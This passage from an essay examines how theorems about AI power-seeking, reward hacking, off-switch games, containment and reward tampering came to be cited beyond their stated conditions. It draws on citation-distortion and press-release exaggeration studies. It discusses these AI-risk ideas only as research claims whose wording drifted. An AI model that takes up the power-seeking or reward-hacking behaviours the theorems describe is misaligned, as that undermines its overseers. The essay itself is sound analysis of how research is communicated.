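One researcher blamed the way the field recruits. The researcher said that very junior people introduce the subject to even more junior people, in short conversations that reduce a detailed argument to an analogy or a suggestive word, and that senior researchers seemed much less confused. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't fit Gladstone, whose founders had studied the research and discussed it with Turner.

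### How citation can turn a hypothesis into a fact

Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of careless citation. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) mapped the 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres.

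Ten of the papers reported relevant experiments. Four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. Authors ignored the other six, and nobody published a rebuttal of them. Review articles, which contained no new data, then multiplied the effect, and 63% of all citation chains in the network ran through a single review.

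Greenberg also found hypotheses that later papers cited as facts. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the muscle. A later paper cited it when stating, without qualification, that the deposits appear before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim about timing, and about a quarter of the citations they gave for it were to papers that contained nothing on the subject.

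Similarly, Gladstone's survey presented Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources as a mathematical result, although no new proof had appeared in between.

The muscle study offers evidence that communities are partly to blame. In a simulation, Greenberg amended the papers that supported the claim to acknowledge comparable evidence against it, and five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network. Authors also played a large part. One laboratory had produced all four of the supportive papers and two of the neglected ones. It never cited one of its own neglected papers, although it cited other experimental papers about the protein 104 times. Incentives may also have mattered, since Greenberg found the same distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used the claim to justify their requests.

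Researchers have since applied the method elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the literature on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An analysis that started from 51 follow-up studies found a "frenzy of mutual citation" among authors who believed in the operation, while an article questioning its effectiveness received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* examines two sets of claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water. The study traced chains of citations, through a network of 2,926 documents for the water claims alone, to see how many end in a document that doesn't make the claim or makes it without giving a source.

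These studies show that a field can come to believe what its own citations say without any conditions specific to AI research. They don't show how often this happens, because each follows only one or two claims.

The method would also need changing before anyone could use it on alignment theorems. The evidence against the muscle claim was in separate papers, which authors could leave uncited, whereas a theorem's conditions are in the same paper as the theorem. A map of who cites whom could therefore show no problem even if every citing sentence misstated the result, so someone would have to compare each sentence with the mathematics.

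### What people stood to gain

In 2022, as he finished his doctorate, Turner described his motives in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. He had felt insecure about his credentials and decided to become respected first. He worried about upvotes, winning arguments and being "defensible against criticism". He stayed with familiar problems with clear boundaries "because it felt good to knock out new theorems". He concluded that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. He was also proud that NeurIPS had selected two of his papers for spotlights.

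This account explains Turner's choice of problem better than it explains any overstatement. Someone who fears criticism has a good reason to hedge, and Turner did hedge. The fear might explain why he wanted a proof, because a correct proof is hard to attack, but it doesn't explain why he gave his first announcement a broader title than the proof could support. Turner also wrote that he had fought to keep his dissertation's tone focused on "the sharp dangers" of advanced AI, which he considered the thing that mattered. That remark may be more relevant to the title, because an author who believes a danger is real and urgent has a reason to state a result forcefully, even without expecting personal reward.

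One commenter thought Turner was being too hard on himself, because beginners do need to earn credibility and backing up public claims with careful arguments is a good way to do it. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope was more worried. He described a pressure to make work defensible within the frameworks of high-status researchers, which pushes a whole community towards those researchers' views. If he is right, people who already thought of AIs as reward-maximising agents would have accepted a theorem about such agents more readily than a paper questioning that view.

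Turner's testimony has an obvious weakness. He gave it after deciding that his papers misdescribed what reward does, so he was looking for the faults that had led him to that mistake. He might have remembered the same years differently if he still thought the theorems were useful.

Lipton and Steinhardt describe similar pressures in machine learning generally. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced researcher told him that his paper needed more equations. The researcher didn't approve of this, but knew that equations tend to convince reviewers that a paper is deep, even when they are hard to decipher. Steinhardt admits that he once included a technical discussion of limited relevance that might have made a paper look deeper. They also criticise the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It offers a theorem for convex problems, where a training method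 can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, but the paper is mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong.

Lipton and Steinhardt's nearest parallel to the alignment cases is the "no free lunch" theorem. They say researchers commonly invoke it to justify methods without guarantees, although it doesn't rule out methods that have them. So over-reading theorems did not start with alignment researchers.

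Lipton and Steinhardt suspect the causes are a shortage of experienced reviewers, press attention, and investors who sometimes fund a company based on a single paper, though they label this speculation. Their opinion paper deliberately takes its examples from their own work and that of researchers they admire, so it can't show how common these faults are. A useful question it suggests for authors is whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction. In 2024 Turner's answer was that he would not rely on optimal policies to predict how trained systems behave.

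### Do press offices gain from exaggeration?

The evidence about press releases is much better. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a release or story as exaggerated only if it went further than the article. The last two columns of the table show how many releases led to at least one news story.

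| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after a careful release | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Careful releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

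Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases. The containment story followed this pattern, as many reporters copied the Max Planck Institute's release.

In each row, exaggerated releases were only about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Exaggeration may still help, because the data are also compatible with a gain of 20 points, and press officers might exaggerate most when a study is dull, which would hide the benefit. But people may also be overstating results for a reward they only imagine. Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off. Releases that qualified a causal claim got coverage 69% of the time, against 51% for those that didn't, although few releases contained caveats.

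In Sumner and colleagues' data, only 10% to 18% of stories were exaggerated when the press release was careful. The reports about Cohen's paper don't fit that pattern, because several headlines were wild even though Oxford's release was careful. Journalists also had Cohen's tweets, a source the study didn't measure, which may explain the difference.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) set out to replicate the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. A further paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, tested whether universities had become more careful after the publicity. The link between overstated releases and overstated news was still strong, but the share of releases that overstated a cause had fallen from 28% in 2014 to 13% in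 2015. With so few releases, the true figures could have been from 16% to 45% in the first year and from 6% to 25% in the second, so the fall may be chance. The abstract warns that the evidence is only correlational. The word "following" in the title is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean "because of".

### Where the conditions first went missing

The table shows where each of the main results first lost a condition that mattered, and the most serious change that came later.

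| Result | First clear overstatement | Who made it | Most serious later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Title of the 2019 announcement | Turner | AI systems "will engage in power seeking behaviors by default" |
| Coherence | Omohundro's 2007 paper and 2008 talk | Omohundro, using other people's theorems | Any system that doesn't maximise expected utility throws away resources |
| Off-switch game | Slides from 2019 | Russell, a co-author | Summaries that omit how far researchers are from a proof |
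| Incomplete goals | Caption in the paper | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Reward hacking "by default" under "mild conditions" |
| Hackable rewards | Abstract of the paper | Skalse and colleagues | "Essentially no" safe proxies, with no mention of which policies |
| Containment | Press release, after looser wording in the paper | Max Planck Institute | An "almost definitely not" on whether we could control a superintelligence |
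| Tampering with reward | News headlines | Journalists quoting Cohen | AI "will soon destroy mankind" |

In four of the seven cases, a theorem's own author was the first to overstate it. This count makes authors look more responsible than they are, because they write about a result before anyone else can and are therefore more likely to make the first mistake. It also gives equal weight to a loosely worded caption and a forecast of human extinction.

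The two results about imperfect goals best fit the prediction about authors. A better abstract from Skalse and colleagues would probably have prevented the mistakes that seem to have been copied from it, but the phrase "mild conditions" came from a later survey.

Turner and his readers share responsibility for the power-seeking theorems being cited beyond their assumptions. His first title was too broad, but a narrower one might not have stopped Jeremie Harris from omitting the theorems' conditions, since he already knew them.

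The misuse of the coherence theorems is the clearest case of a community's failure. The theorems state their assumptions, yet the error survived for more than fifteen years among people who prided themselves on careful reasoning. The theorems' authors did nothing wrong, but someone could still call this an author's error, since Omohundro made the argument about AI.

The press office was mainly responsible for overstating the containment result, although the paper's use of the word "impossible" made this easier. In Cohen's case, the main responsibility lay with headline writers, although his tweet was easy to quote without its conditions.

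The off-switch game is the mildest case and perhaps the most useful for judging incentives, because Russell was more careful in his book than in his slides. Cohen was more careful in his paper than on Twitter, and Harris's interview was more carefully worded than its description. When the same person is careful in one place and careless in another, the carelessness can't come from not knowing the conditions.

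Lack of space, the obvious alternative to incentives, can't fully explain why writers drop qualifications, because a single word is often enough to qualify a claim. In the abstract of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for example, Carlsmith writes that very intelligent agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over humans. Even in a headline, "suggest" takes up barely more room than "show". Writers choose the stronger word when the weaker one would fit, presumably because they think it will attract more readers.

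Unconnected authors have repeatedly made broad claims, which also points to incentives. The abstracts of two 2026 papers on imperfect goals, by different teams, claim more than their theorems prove. The title *There are no coherence theorems* is also overstated, and its author was criticising an argument for AI risk. This suggests that overstatement doesn't come only from people eager to believe in the danger.

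We can't tell from these seven cases how often any of this happens. They are well known partly because something went wrong, and nobody writes a correction for a theorem that everybody cites correctly. There is even less evidence about motives. Turner's recollections don't explain why Russell shortened a slide, or why a press officer left out the sentence that began with "Assuming". Researchers could at least measure the authors' share of the responsibility by giving two groups of readers the same paper, with a broad title for one group and a narrow title for the other, and asking each what the paper proves.
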